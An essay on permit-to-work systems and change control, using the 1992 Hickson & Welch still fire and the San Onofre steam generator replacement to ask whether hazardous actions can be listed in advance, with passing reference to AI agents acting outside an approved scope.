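# Why permit systems depend on a list of hazardous actions, and what happens when an agent acts outside it

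## How a permit-to-work system works and what it must know in advance

A permit-to-work system is a formal procedure for controlling dangerous jobs. Before a job starts, an authorized person finds out what the work involves, decides which precautions it needs, and signs a permit that allows named people to do that work at a stated place and time. Refineries, chemical plants, offshore platforms and military sites use permits mostly for maintenance, because maintenance crews often have to remove the safeguards that normally protect everyone.

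The standard British account of these systems is *Guidance on permit-to-work systems* (2005), which the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national regulator of workplace safety, published for the petroleum, chemical and allied industries. People in the trade usually call it HSG250, after its series code. The UK Ministry of Defence's policy *Permit to Work* (reissued June 2026) still refers readers to HSG250 for the kinds of work that should have a permit.

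A permit-to-work system sorts jobs into kinds and attaches precautions to each kind. However, a worker may find a way of doing a job that nobody has classified. Safety engineers have faced this problem for decades with human crews, and it now also arises with AI agents, programs in which a language model acts through software tools within a stated scope of work. What happens in such cases depends on what the people who issue permits have to know beforehand, which is easiest to see by following one job from start to finish.

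### One welding job, from request to hand-back

Suppose a bracket on the outside of a solvent tank has cracked and a contractor wants to weld it. Welding is hot work, the trade's term for work that produces flame, heat or sparks.

The job starts with a written request in which a maintenance supervisor states which tank, which bracket, what the welder will do and when. Healthy Working Lives' *Permit to work*, a page from a Scottish advice service for employers, lists the minimum contents of the permit form: the location, the equipment affected, a description of the work, the hazards, the precautions, the emergency procedures and the protective equipment. The last four depend on the first three. If the supervisor writes "repair bracket" and leaves out the welding, the issuer has very little information for identifying the hazards and choosing precautions.

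Next, a competent person assesses the risk. The Ministry of Defence's *Hot Working* (2026) requires the manager to consider first whether the job needs heat at all (the usual alternatives are cold cutting, hydraulic shears and water jets) and to document the answer. The assessor then needs facts about this particular tank. A drum that has been emptied but not cleaned can explode when heat turns the residue into vapour. Heat also travels through a steel wall, so a lining or sealant on the far side can ignite or give off toxic fumes out of the welder's sight.

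Not every risky job needs a permit. The Ministry of Defence's *Flow Chart* (2026) starts with whether the task could harm people, the environment or the plant, then covers whether the manager has a risk assessment and a safe system of work (the ordinary written method for doing the job safely). A permit is compulsory only if these do not reduce the risk to an acceptable level and the task needs further formal controls. Some hot work does not need a permit, though welding on a solvent tank much more clearly does. For construction sites, HSE's *Process fire risks* gives three basic precautions (clear away combustible material, have extinguishers ready, keep a careful watch) and mentions that a permit can help on larger projects.

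The issuer then picks the form, which for welding the bracket is a hot-work permit. If the welder had to climb inside the tank, the job would also need the controls for confined spaces, where gas can build up or oxygen can run short.

Choosing the hot-work form means taking specific precautions, which the Ministry of Defence sets out. The crew cleans the tank, clears it of gas or fills it with an inert gas. A competent person tests the atmosphere with a gas detector. Combustible material is moved away or protected. The gas-welding equipment has non-return valves and flashback arrestors, which stop a flame from running back up the hose towards the gas supply. If the job requires it, a fire watcher stands by whose only task is to look for fire.

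The issuer, whom the Ministry of Defence calls the sanctioning officer, then visits the site, checks all this and looks for other live permits that could interfere with this one before signing. The importance of looking for other permits became plain after the Piper Alpha oil platform burned in 1988 with two permits open on one pump. The person in charge of the work signs to accept the conditions. The issuer and the person in charge must never be the same person, and for high-hazard work a second authoriser countersigns. Copies of the permit go on display at the worksite and at a central point.

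During the welding, the person in charge stays at the work area and lets the crew do only the task on the permit. If that person has to leave, the crew stops and makes the area safe. If the job stops for any other reason before it is finished, the issuer records the state of the plant, and nobody may restart work based on the old signature alone.

The permit stays open after the welding ends. Somebody watches the area for at least 60 minutes in case something is smouldering, the crew removes slag and debris, and any smoke detectors the crew disabled for the job go back into service. Then the two sides sign the equipment back to its operators. *Permits Around the World*, Barrett and Scott's 2012 review of practice at about 90 oil, gas and petrochemical sites that two engineers had surveyed for insurers, includes a case that shows why this last check exists. A maintenance crew returned a pump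 with a drain hose still attached and the drain valve open. When operators flooded the pump, hydrocarbon escaped into an area where a team was working.

### The list behind the form

This process starts only if somebody recognises the bracket repair as hot work and already knows what hot work requires. HSE's HSG250 lists "clear identification of the types of work considered hazardous" among the essential features of a permit system, alongside clear authority, training and auditing.

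Paragraph 17 gives examples of jobs that may need a permit:

- work of any type that uses or generates heat, and work that may produce sparks or other sources of ignition
- work that may release a flammable or toxic substance, or open a pressure system
- work on high-voltage or otherwise dangerous electrical equipment
- entry into tanks and other confined spaces
- work with hazardous substances, including explosives and radioactive materials
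- diving, pressure testing and intervention in oil or gas wells
- maintenance that takes a critical safety system out of service, and work that affects escape or rescue
- "any other potentially high-risk operation"

Other bodies' lists differ slightly. Healthy Working Lives includes work at height and crane lifts, and the Ministry of Defence gives six kinds of work but says there may be more. HSE describes the advice in HSG250 as general and not exhaustive. So it would be unfair to read paragraph 17 as an attempt to name every dangerous job. It is still the kind of list a permit system needs, because it sets out kinds of work before the work starts and determines which controls apply.

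The entries catch work in quite different ways, though, and the differences matter more than the length of the list.

Some entries name an activity, such as welding or diving. These are easy to apply because a supervisor can usually tell whether a job is a dive, but they miss any method that nobody has named. Barrett and Scott found that the named activities varied widely between sites. Permits for hot work, cold work and confined spaces were common, but only 46% of the sites had one for excavation, 20% for radiography, 13% for vehicle entry and 5% for work at height. Not all of these are gaps, since a site without a vehicle permit may well cover vehicles under hot work. But a petrol engine or a temporary electrical supply can produce a spark in an area full of vapour, and neither looks like hot work to someone who pictures a welder. Such activities often fell between the permit types until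 some sites added a separate class for "spark potential". Other sites used hot-work permits for opening process pipework, which posed no ignition hazard, because they regarded the job as especially dangerous.

A permit system can also define a category by place. HSG250 allows for a rule that all work inside a designated area needs authorisation, apart from normal operations. Nobody then has to classify the method, since a hand file, a laser cutter and a robot all need permission. Barrett and Scott found a single combined permit in use at a few oil and gas sites with high levels of hydrogen sulphide, a poisonous gas, because all work there was considered highly hazardous. This approach depends on drawing the boundary correctly. At a large gas plant under construction, managers had not yet applied the permit rules because no hydrocarbons had reached the area. But the area also held insulating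 material that could burn. Welders were working on a pipe rack above a stack of it when hot slag fell on it, and the managers had to evacuate the site.

Other categories are based on a physical hazard. The Ministry of Defence defines hot work as any activity or process that generates flame, heat or an incendiary spark and brings a foreseeable risk of fire or explosion. The definition mentions welding only as an example, and it covers tools that produce heat as a by-product, such as grinders, as well as those designed to produce it, such as welding torches.

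The last entry in paragraph 17 covers any job the rest of the list misses, provided somebody considers it potentially high-risk.

### How far a category can reach

The best argument that permits can cover unfamiliar jobs is that they categorise work by place and by hazard. If a supplier starts selling a cutting device that no safety officer has seen before, and it gets hot, using it counts as hot work. The gas test and the fire watch then apply from the first day, without anyone having to list the device. Hazards change much more slowly than tools, so a short list of them (ignition, poisoning, lack of oxygen, electric shock, stored pressure, falls) covers a long and growing list of methods.

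That seems right as far as it goes, with three limits.

First, somebody still has to know that the method produces the hazard. This is easy with a torch and harder with a cleaning chemical that heats up when it meets an old residue. Whether the chemical is covered also depends on the wording. The Ministry of Defence's phrase, ignition "by means of tools or equipment", arguably excludes it, while HSG250's phrase about work of any type that generates heat would include it. HSE's *Permit to Work Systems*, a page for the officials who assess safety reports from chemical sites, lists failure to recognise the hazards where the work takes place and use of the wrong type of permit among the possible causes of a major accident.

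Second, a rule can require a permit for a job without showing how to make the job safe. A rule that covers all work in an area will apply to an unfamiliar machine, but the issuer will need a fresh risk assessment to find precautions that suit it. A hazard category is more useful because it comes with precautions. For example, removing flammable vapour helps whatever makes the spark.

Third, a job can fall into two categories when the issuer recognises only one. Barrett and Scott describe an ordinary hot-work permit issued for welding in a space below floor level with difficult access. Nobody had recognised the space as a confined area, so the crew had the right permit for welding but was working without half the controls it needed.

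Unlike the rest of the list, the residual clause applies only once someone has judged an operation to be high-risk, and it does not help them make that judgment. Much the same is true of the Ministry of Defence flow chart. Almost any maintenance task could in principle harm someone, so the real decision comes later, when a manager judges whether the existing controls reduce the risk to "an acceptable level". This is a sensible rule for an experienced manager, but it means that the system's coverage of new kinds of work depends on how well the manager can imagine the hazards at the time.

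Wilkins Safety (2017), a consultancy, reports an HSE study of small and medium-sized factories in which two-thirds of permits did not adequately identify potential hazards. The figure is second-hand and probably doesn't reflect the best sites, but in each case someone had already decided that the job needed a permit and had the form in hand. Barrett and Scott saw similar habits at larger sites, where people ticked boxes without much thought. At some of these sites, every permit carried the special instruction to "work safely" and no other precaution. If people miss hazards with a checklist in front of them, they will probably miss more under a clause that relies on them to suspect a hazard unprompted.

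### What a permit needs

The case against permits as a control on inventive workers can now be put in steps. For a permit to control a job, four things have to hold:

1. Somebody describes the job before it starts, in enough detail to show what makes it dangerous.
2. The description triggers a category that the issuer already has.
3. The category carries precautions that suit it. For hot work, people know from long experience that gas tests and fire watches help.
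4. Somebody notices if the work departs from the description.

If the first fails, the issuer approves something other than what will happen. If the second fails, the job goes ahead under ordinary instructions or the wrong form. If the third fails, the signed permit lists precautions that are irrelevant to the job. If the fourth fails, a good permit is applied to a different job from the one it was written for.

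The thesis is that permits work only where hazardous actions are enumerable, meaning that the people who issue permits can list the actions and review them in advance. Mathematicians use the word more broadly, for any set whose members can be put in a sequence, even an endless one. The set of all possible typed commands is enumerable in that sense, but no issuer could review all of it.

The thesis is defensible in a weaker form, that every way an action could do harm must fall under a category the issuer has and will recognise. The stronger form, that every dangerous action must appear on a list, is false, as the new cutting device shows. The weaker requirement is fairly easy to meet for welding, because the ways a hot tool can hurt people are few and well known. It would be much harder to meet for a worker whose actions do harm in other ways, and it is far from obvious that anyone has a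 comparably short list for an AI agent with a login and a web browser. The disagreement over permits is mostly about whether the list of harms stays short as the list of methods grows.

### Forbidding by default

An obvious reply is to list the safe actions instead of the hazardous ones. Computer security calls this an allowlist. It forbids everything it doesn't name, like an email filter that accepts only known contacts. A denylist forbids only what it names, like a filter that blocks certain senders. A new spammer gets past the denylist until someone adds the address, but the allowlist blocks the spammer from the start.

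A permit-to-work system uses both a denylist and an allowlist. Before work starts, it is a denylist, because only jobs of the listed kinds need a permit and all other work proceeds under normal procedures. Once the issuer has signed the permit, it becomes an allowlist, because the Ministry of Defence requires the person in charge to make sure that the crew carries out only the task on the permit. If a rule requires permits for all work in a designated area, the system is an allowlist there before work starts, too.

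So the objection that permits fail on unlisted dangers applies fully only to the decision about whether a job needs a permit. Once issued, a permit forbids any method it doesn't authorise, including methods nobody foresaw. Critics of permits tend to overlook this advantage.

An allowlist still requires someone to list actions, but the list is of safe actions instead of dangerous ones. That person must correctly judge which actions are acceptable in this place and alongside whatever else is going on, and must decide how much detail to use in describing them. "Weld the bracket on tank 4 with the portable arc set" excludes most surprises. "Repair the bracket" leaves the method open, so a worker who invents a bad method is still inside the permit. If the description is too detailed, the crew has to come back for a new signature whenever a bolt turns out to be seized. Sites settle the level of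 detail by custom. A competent welder and a competent issuer have the same understanding of what "weld the bracket" includes, and the permit depends on that understanding without stating it.

### The duty to stop

No description covers everything, so the system relies partly on workers to catch what is missing. Under HSG250, workers who are in doubt, or who find that conditions have changed, should stop and seek advice. The Ministry of Defence requires everyone on the job to stop, if it is safe, and immediately ask for instructions when they doubt any of the precautions, when they cannot meet the permit's conditions, or when conditions change.

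This covers many situations that the list cannot, because the issuer does not have to describe them in advance. A welder who opens a panel and finds a cable that is not on the drawing does not need a category for it. Anything unexpected triggers the same known response, and the issuer can look at the facts before anything irreversible happens.

A rule to stop when in doubt works only if the worker has a doubt. A worker who knows the permit and sees a mismatch will probably stop, but one who has never seen the permit has nothing to compare the job with. Barrett and Scott describe insulation crews who used a cherry picker (a vehicle with a raised work platform) at several places around a hydrocarbon plant, all under one permit. Individual workers had not seen the permit and did not know of any limits on where they could take the vehicle, so they had no reason to stop. A worker who has just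 thought of a clever shortcut is in a similar position, because a good idea does not feel doubtful to the person who has it. The rule about changed conditions does not help much either, since the tank is the same as it was this morning and only the plan has changed. The worker has to treat a change of method as a reason to ask, even when the new method looks better.

### Is the list really the point?

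Many practitioners would say that this discussion puts too much weight on the list of hazardous actions. HSE's *Why are permit to work systems important?* describes permits as effectively a means of communication between managers, supervisors, operators and the people who do the work, and as a way to coordinate jobs that might conflict. John Gould, a consultant who audited permit systems for Environmental Resources Management, calls the permit a record of the conversation between issuer and receiver in a 2007 article, reprinted in IChemE's *Loss Prevention Bulletin* (2020). On this view, the form matters because two people with different knowledge have to talk at the worksite to complete it. For example, an operator remembers what a tank held last month, and a welder knows how hot its wall will get. Together they may well spot a danger that isn't on any list.

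This is a good objection, and it fits how the rules work in practice. The Ministry of Defence advises permits whenever two or more groups need to coordinate to avoid endangering each other, a criterion about people rather than kinds of hazard. The objection also explains why HSE warns that issuing a permit does not by itself make a job safe, and that a permit does not replace a sound risk assessment.

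The objection weakens the third of the four requirements, since the issuer may not need ready-made precautions if a good conversation can produce them. It barely affects the second, because the conversation takes place only for jobs that somebody has brought to the issuer, and people bring them because of the category, the boundary or the worker's suspicion. The objection also depends on the receiver being able to say what he is going to do. A welder can do that, but someone who will work out the method along the way can describe only the goal.

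HSE's guidance, HSG250, advises sites not to apply permits to all activities, because experience has shown that doing so can weaken the whole system. Gould's audits, at sites from refineries to makers of personal care products, suggest how this happens. He found that companies regularly asked issuers to produce ten to thirty permits within one or two hours, which leaves between two and twelve minutes for each. The Ministry of Defence requires a site check at the start of every task, but two minutes is hardly enough time to walk to the site. The few jobs that need attention get less of it. Issuers start to tick every item of protective equipment to avoid blame, so workers have to guess which items matter, and the permit becomes a paper exercise. Too many permits was the most common failing Gould saw, and cutting the number was the one recommendation he thought applied almost everywhere.

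This advice comes from experience with human issuers, who get tired and have queues outside the office. A program that checked each request would not have these problems, but it would still need something to check the request against.

Gould's main remedy is to take routine jobs out of the permit system and control them through standard operating instructions and trained staff. This is sensible advice, but it requires another list, of the jobs that count as routine. Workers don't discuss a job on that list with a permit issuer unless somebody notices that it is different this time. They also don't discuss jobs that never reach the permit office, such as the cleaning of a still at the Hickson and Welch chemical works in 1992.

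## Hickson and Welch, 1992: the job for which no permit was written

Hickson & Welch made organic chemicals at Castleford in West Yorkshire. On 21 September 1992 a crew had been raking sludge out of a tank when a jet of flame shot from the opening, killing five employees. The site had issued permits for taking the lid off the tank and for sealing its inlet pipe, but nobody had written one for the raking. The main account is HSE's official investigation report, *The fire at Hickson & Welch Ltd* (1994). Patterson (1995), the company's safety manager, gives the company's account in *Case Study*, and agrees with HSE about the chemistry but disputes some of the emphasis.

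### The still and its residue

The tank, known on site as 60 still base, was a steel cylinder 7.9 metres long that held 45,500 litres. Steam coils inside it heated leftover liquor from the manufacture of nitrotoluenes, which the company sold as raw material for other chemicals. The useful part boiled off, leaving a residue rich in dinitrotoluenes and nitrocresols. These compounds decompose when hot and give off more heat as they do. In a large mass the heat cannot escape fast enough, so the temperature climbs and the reaction speeds up, a process called thermal runaway.

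Senior managers knew about the hazard, and the company controlled distillation carefully. According to Patterson, two laboratories tested every batch by holding small samples of the residue at 200°C or 225°C for several hours. A distillation normally went ahead only if the samples heated themselves by less than 5°C. Operators also stopped each distillation while about half of the contents could still boil, because boiling carries heat away.

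None of this applied to cleaning. The still had been in use since 1961 and nobody had ever opened it to clean it. HSE found that its operating procedures did not mention cleaning it out, although the factory had formal procedures for cleaning other stills, some of them using specialist contractors with high-pressure water jets. Patterson thinks that accounts of the fire make too much of the 30 years without cleaning. He points out that operators pumped out the liquid residue after every second batch, and that for most of that time nobody had noticed any build-up.

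Both accounts agree that the still held far more sludge than usual that September. On 10 September operators had used its vacuum to suck thick residue out of two storage tanks, which Patterson describes as "completely outside documented procedures". The company estimated that they transferred about 3,640 litres. The operators could not pump all of it out, so they ran two more distillations on top of what was left. Afterwards, 10 hours of pumping still left about 35 cm of sludge, enough to bury the lowest steam coil, and further attempts blocked the pipes.

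### The morning of 21 September

By HSE's timings, the area manager arrived at 8 am and found that nobody had made the preparations he had asked for over the weekend. The tanks that fed the still were full, so he needed it back in service. An employee pushed a metal rod into the sludge and estimated its depth at 34 cm.

At 9.45 the manager ordered steam through the bottom coil to soften the sludge, with advice to keep the temperature inside the still below 90°C. (Patterson gives the limit as 80°C.) The 90°C limit was based on the flashpoint of the main product, the temperature at which a liquid gives off enough vapour to catch fire. Nobody had considered a runaway reaction when setting it, but it would probably have been low enough to prevent one. Patterson says that heating nitrotoluenes on a plant scale becomes dangerous at about 100°C.

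Nobody could tell how hot the sludge was, because the thermometer probe sat above it and measured the air just inside the access opening. The steam regulator was defective, so operators set the supply by hand, opening the main valve until they saw steam escape from a relief valve. The relief valve opened at a higher pressure than it should have, and HSE estimated that the steam in the coil was at about 180°C. During a distillation, boiling liquid would have carried the heat away, but thick sludge conducts heat badly, so the layer against the coil stayed at about the temperature of the steam.

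By 10.15 a scaffold and a skip were in place, and a team leader wrote a permit for a fitter to remove the lid. The fitter signed on at 11.10 and went to lunch soon after. The manager was worried about the delay. The operatives who were waiting to rake offered to take the lid off, so the same team leader wrote another permit. The job took them about half an hour. The employee who had measured the sludge then scooped some out with a piece of aluminium cladding and told the manager that it was gritty, with the consistency of soft butter. The manager did not look for himself. He assumed the sludge was a thermally stable tar and did not ask for a laboratory analysis or a test for flammable vapour.

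Two technicians raked for about an hour with a 2.5-metre iron rake they had found on the ground. It could not reach the back of the still, so at 12.50 the manager ordered extensions. At about this time the fitter came back from lunch, someone realised that the inlet pipe was still open, and the fitter received a permit to blank it (close it off with a plate). The temperature gauge showed 48°C. The manager ordered the steam off, and an operative who had come on shift at 1 pm closed the valve.

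At 1.15 the manager left for lunch. Five minutes later the one man still on the scaffold saw a blue light inside the still. It immediately turned into an orange flame, and he jumped clear. A jet of flame cut through a control building, killing two people instantly and burning two others so badly that they died in hospital. It then struck the main office block 55 metres away, where smoke overcame a fifth employee, who died two days later. HSE calculated that the jet had lasted 25 seconds.

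### Three permits for two jobs

Two later HSE publications, the guidance HSG250 and the web page *The fire at Hickson & Welch Limited, Castleford. 21st September 1992*, give different numbers of permits. According to the 1994 report, which supports the web page's count, the team leader issued three permits, two for the lid and one for the inlet. The lid needed two because the work passed from the fitter to the operatives. The fire destroyed all three forms, but HSE concluded that none referred specifically to raking out the sludge.

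The site's rules dated from March 1989. A job generally began with a written work request, which led to a job card with a safety planning certificate. The team leader who filled in the certificate had to decide whether the job also needed one of five permits: electrical isolation, burning, vessel entry, excavation or "hazardous work". Team leaders could issue a hazardous work permit themselves, but burning and vessel entry permits needed a manager's authorisation. Whoever issued the papers had to go through the scope, hazards and precautions with the people doing the work.

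The site already had a category that could have covered the raking. The team leader used the hazardous work form three times that day on the same vessel, and nothing in HSE's description of the system suggests that it excluded cleaning. HSE does not give a single reason why nobody used it a fourth time, but the rules suggest two. The procedure started with a work request, which suits a job that production staff hand to a maintenance fitter. Here process technicians were working on their own plant with a tool they had picked up off the ground, so no handover prompted the paperwork. They also raked from outside, through the opening, so nobody had an obvious reason to think of the vessel-entry permit.

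A crew with a permit to open a vessel may also assume the permit covers whatever they opened the vessel to do. Riley and Weyman (1995), in *A Survey of Permit-to-Work Systems and Forms*, interviewed 50 fitters, supervisors and managers at 19 small and medium-sized chemical companies. Of the fitters, 53% said they would check with a supervisor if the work turned out to differ from the permit, but 35% said they would probably carry on and do what was needed. Few supervisors or managers expected fitters to carry on.

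The permit system was even less likely to cover the heating than the raking. The operators opened a steam valve for every distillation, and the manager ordered the heating half an hour before the team leader wrote the first permit.

### Would a permit have revealed the danger?

HSE suggests in HSG250 that a permit for the raking might have let people identify the hazards. That depends on what the permit would have required. A standard permit for cleaning a vessel that had held flammable liquid would probably have required a gas test, isolation and non-sparking tools.

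HSE criticised the company for not doing a gas test for flammable vapour, and a bad reading might have stopped the job. But the air near the opening was at roughly 48°C, well below the flashpoint, so the test could easily have come back clean. The crew would have learned nothing about the sludge around the coil from a clean result, and might well have been reassured by it.

Non-sparking tools would have made no difference. The operative who shut off the steam had told a workmate that wooden rakes might be better, because in 1973 sparks from a metal drill had started a fire in a still. The worry was sensible, and the coroner's jury later listed the metal rake among the contributory factors. But HSE's laboratory tested five possible causes of ignition, including sparks and friction from the rake, and discounted all of them except self-heating. Judging by the operative's remark, the conversation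 that a permit forces, which some consider its real value, would very likely have turned to sparks, because the 1973 fire was the accident people remembered.

Isolation is the standard precaution most likely to have prevented the fire. Blanking the inlet only keeps new liquid out of the vessel, which was not the problem here. But an issuer who insisted on isolating every source of energy before anyone removed the lid would also have shut off the steam, and that might have prevented the fire even if nobody understood why. The steam would have had to be shut off early, since the flame came about 20 minutes after the operative closed the valve. But the plan relied on steam to make the sludge soft enough to rake, so an issuer who accepted the plan would probably have made an exception for it.

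Only a test of the sludge itself would have revealed the reaction. The company had the equipment and used it routinely. Patterson reports that when the company's investigators later tested material from one of the two tanks that operators had emptied into the still, it heated itself by more than 250°C, against the usual limit of 5°C. Operators had sampled the still before each of the last two distillations, with that sludge already in it, but the results were normal, perhaps because the sample jars had caught mostly liquid. To test the sludge, somebody would have had to ask for a sample from the bottom of the still.

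A permit form would have prompted that request only if it made someone ask what the residue was and how it behaved when heated. Many forms at the time did not. Riley and Weyman found a space for precautions on 95% of the permits they collected but a space for identifying hazards on only 20%. Supervisors often identified the hazards without writing them down, "in the authoriser's head". Hickson & Welch, with about 900 employees, was much larger than the companies in the survey, so the survey is evidence about the industry's habits and not about the Castleford form.

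At Castleford the authoriser was a team leader who had returned to the plant two weeks earlier after ten years away. The team leader had taken a refresher course on the permit system in August but had no refresher training on the plant itself. Approval from a more senior manager would not necessarily have helped, because the area manager, the obvious person to ask, thought the sludge was tar even though he had worked at the factory for over 30 years and had once run this plant.

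So HSG250's "might" seems about right. An ordinary cleaning permit, issued by the people there that morning, would probably not have revealed a self-heating reaction. It could still have helped by delaying the job or sending the question to someone outside the group. Technical staff elsewhere in the company understood these residues well. In 1988 an earlier area manager had written that distilling large amounts of potentially unstable material in this still was "not wise", though plant trials later that year gave more reassuring results. In June 1992 a senior technologist warned of a major accident on the distillation system within five years. He had the continuous stills in mind, but he would surely have had questions about heating a deep layer of residue with steam.

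### Three ways a catalogue can miss a job

The accident is often summarised as a missing permit, which runs together three different failures:

- **The job is missing from the catalogue.** No category covers it, so even a careful supervisor who checks the list will find nothing.
- **The catalogue covers the job, but nobody recognises it.** A suitable category exists and nobody connects it with the work in front of them.
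- **The issuer does not know the hazard.** Somebody recognises the job and fills in the right form, but the precautions leave out what will actually hurt people.

The operating procedures at Castleford did not cover cleaning this still, but the permit system had a category wide enough to include it. No permit was written for the job because nobody recognised that it belonged in that category. If someone had, the next problem would probably have been that the issuer did not know about the hazard.

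Case 7 in HSE's HSG250 shows a similar failure by the issuer, but here the job was recognised as hazardous. The job was welding on pipe supports, and welding is about the easiest job to recognise as hot work. The site issued a permit, but the permit did not address the risk from the surroundings. A longer list of jobs would not have helped, since welding was already on it.

Each failure needs a different remedy. A missing category can be added once somebody has thought of it. If people fail to recognise a listed job, they need a trigger that is hard to overlook, such as a rule that covers all work on a particular vessel. An issuer who does not know the hazard needs to learn about it or be required to consult someone who knows it.

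This also limits what the fire shows about permits in general. Thermal runaway in nitrotoluene residues was a known hazard with a known test, which the company applied to every batch, but that knowledge never reached the people who decided to turn on the steam. The fire is therefore not evidence that hazards are too numerous to list.

### Making novelty the trigger

HSE's lessons for the industry correspond fairly closely to these failures. Companies should have safe systems of work for every aspect of operating and maintaining a plant, including rare operations. People who issue permits should know enough about the plant's hazards, and those returning to an old post should have recorded refresher training before they can issue permits again.

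Hickson and Welch used the still to empty the storage tanks. HSE advises companies to treat using a plant for a different process or purpose, as happened here, as a plant change that needs rigorous assessment. A manager at an appropriate level should authorise any non-routine operation before it starts and make sure that the hazards have been identified and the precautions settled. This rule needs no list of dangerous jobs because it applies whenever a job is new.

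Such a rule would have been easy to apply here. Employees had told a shift manager that nobody had ever cleaned the still, and he discussed the clean-out with the area manager on 17 September, four days before the fire. The managers knew the job had not been done before, but no rule required them to act on it.

Hickson & Welch later adopted a similar rule. Patterson describes a "non-routine job permit", which includes a hazard assessment and covers jobs that have no written procedure. A supervisor doesn't have to suspect danger to use it, only to find that the job has no written procedure. Anyone who looked for instructions on cleaning 60 still base would have found none.

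The new permit would be less reliable for a job that looks like an existing one. As with the tank bracket, the wording on the form matters. Scott (1992) warned against entries such as "clear blockage", and "clean out still" would have been just as loose because it would have let the crew decide whether to use steam. Turning on the steam was also a familiar action, and an operator could easily have thought that the distillation procedure covered it, even though the steam was now meant to soften a solid instead of boiling a liquid. A rule about new uses therefore depends on someone noticing that a familiar action has a new purpose. American nuclear regulation tries to make that judgment more systematic with formal tests for changes that could create a new kind of accident.

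## San Onofre, 2009 to 2013: a rule that asks whether a change is new

Operators of American nuclear plants often replace pumps, rewrite procedures and switch to new computer programs. The federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), could not review every change in advance, so a rule dating from 1962 lets operators make many of them without its prior approval. The industry calls the rule 10 CFR 50.59, after its place in the Code of Federal Regulations, where it is titled *Changes, tests, and experiments*.

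The rule depends on the final safety analysis report, which describes how a plant is built and run and which accidents its engineers have analysed. An operator may change what the report describes without asking the NRC, unless the change alters the technical specifications (the operating limits in the licence) or meets any of eight criteria. In those cases the operator must first obtain a licence amendment, which means NRC staff review the change before it is made and members of the public can request a hearing. The rule also covers tests that use equipment outside its design basis, which is similar to HSE's lesson from Castleford about using equipment for a new purpose.

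### The eight criteria

An operator needs an amendment if a change would:

1. make an accident that the safety report already evaluates more than minimally more frequent
2. make a malfunction of safety equipment more than minimally more likely
3. make the consequences of an evaluated accident more than minimally worse
4. make the consequences of an evaluated malfunction more than minimally worse
5. create the possibility of an accident of a different type from any previously evaluated
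6. create the possibility of a malfunction with a different result from any previously evaluated
7. exceed or alter a design limit for one of the barriers that hold in radioactive material
8. depart from a method of calculation that the safety report describes

Criterion 5 tests novelty most directly, and it depends on the safety report's list of accidents already evaluated. A crew may go ahead with a job that is missing from a permit system's list, but a change that could cause an accident missing from the safety report needs approval, so gaps in the report ought to make the rule stricter. This is an advantage over the residual clauses in work permits, which apply only if someone already thinks a job is dangerous.

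But an engineer who applies criterion 5 has to think of an accident that the change could cause, then look for it in the safety report. Although looking it up is fairly easy, the rule doesn't help the engineer think of it.

Before 1999, the wording that preceded Criterion 6 required approval for any possible accident or malfunction "of a different type" (Federal Register 1999). NRC staff proposed letting operators go ahead with a change that created a new type of malfunction, provided that the plant's engineers had already evaluated the result (NRC 1999). NEI 96-07, the industry's handbook for applying the rule, likewise focuses on the result of a malfunction "rather than the cause or type", in a passage that the NRC quotes. If a plant can cope with the loss of a pump, it matters much less why the pump stopped. The analysis then covers causes nobody has thought of, but a new cause of a familiar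 failure no longer counts as new under this criterion.

### Most changes never reach the criteria

Engineers first screen each change to see whether it could harm a function that the plant's design depends on. The NRC lets them drop changes with neutral or good effects at this stage, because only an adverse change could meet any of the eight criteria. They evaluate the remaining changes in writing against all eight, keep the evaluations on file and send the NRC a summary at least every two years.

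A typical reactor goes through about 475 screenings and five evaluations a year, according to *NRC Oversight of Licensee's Use of 10 CFR 50.59 Process* (2014), the NRC Office of the Inspector General's inquiry into the San Onofre case. So engineers ask whether a change could cause a new kind of accident for only about one change in a hundred. That is sensible if they can reliably tell which changes are adverse. However, an engineer who believes that a new part is better than the old one will screen the change out, and then nobody has to ask what new accident it might cause.

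### New steam generators for an old plant

The San Onofre nuclear plant stood on the Californian coast between Los Angeles and San Diego. Its Units 2 and 3 each had two steam generators, heat exchangers about 20 metres tall. Hot water from the reactor flowed up thousands of thin tubes, round a U-shaped bend at the top and back down, while water outside the tubes boiled into steam for the turbines. The tube walls were therefore one of the barriers between the reactor's water and the environment.

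By the early 2000s the original tubes were wearing out. The operator, Southern California Edison, ordered four replacement steam generators from Mitsubishi Heavy Industries and expected the project to cost about $680 million. In 2006 Edison told the NRC that it intended to install them under 10 CFR 50.59. This was normal practice. Since 1989, 53 of the 65 plants with steam generators had replaced them under the rule, and only six had done so after a licence amendment.

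The new generators had the same height and upper diameter as the old ones, but each weighed 23.6 tons more, had a larger heating surface, and held 9,727 tubes instead of 9,350. The tubes were made of a different alloy, and the anti-vibration bars, the strips that steady the tubes at the bend, had been redesigned. Some press reports called this a "like-for-like" replacement, a trade term for an identical part. Edison never treated it as one and carried out a screening.

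According to the NRC Office of the Inspector General, Edison's engineers listed the physical differences during the screening and identified three matters that needed an evaluation. All three concerned methods of calculation, such as using the program ABAQUS instead of ANSYS to compute stresses. In the evaluation, Edison therefore marked criteria 1 to 7 as not applicable, since they concern physical changes, and answered "no" to criterion 8. Edison concluded that it could replace the generators without an amendment, except for some related changes to the technical specifications that did require one.

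At the screening stage, the engineers judged that the physical changes were not adverse, so nobody answered the question of whether the new steam generators made a new type of accident possible.

Three NRC inspectors looked at the package in 2009, as one of 35 items in a routine inspection. The inspector assigned to it had come to the job straight from college, was on roughly his second inspection of this kind, and recalled spending two or three days on the package. The team found nothing wrong.

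### The leak and its cause

On 31 January 2012, operators found a leak in one of Unit 3's steam generators, which had run for about 11 months, and shut the reactor down. Very little radioactivity escaped. Edison's estimate of the dose to a member of the public, reported in the NRC staff's study of the case, *Review of Lessons Learned from the San Onofre Steam Generator Tube Degradation* (Dapas, Dean and Tracy, 2015), works out at one two-millionth of the annual limit. But more than 100 tubes in Unit 3 had worn significantly by rubbing against each other, and eight later failed pressure tests. Inspectors found similar wear on two tubes in Unit 2.

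The cause was fluid-elastic instability. When fluid flows past a flexible tube fast enough, each small movement of the tube changes the flow in a way that pushes the tube further, and the vibration grows. A U-bend can move sideways, out of the plane of the U, or within that plane. Designers everywhere worked to prevent the sideways motion, which is more likely, and assumed that the same measures would also prevent motion within the plane. Those measures did not prevent it at San Onofre. Mitsubishi's computer models had miscalculated the flow around the tubes, so the margin of safety was much smaller than the designers believed, and the anti-vibration bars did not press on the tubes hard enough to hold them.

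According to Dapas and colleagues, this was the first known case of in-plane instability in a steam generator in the nuclear industry, but fluid-elastic instability in general was well known. In 1987, out-of-plane instability helped break a tube at the North Anna plant, also in the United States.

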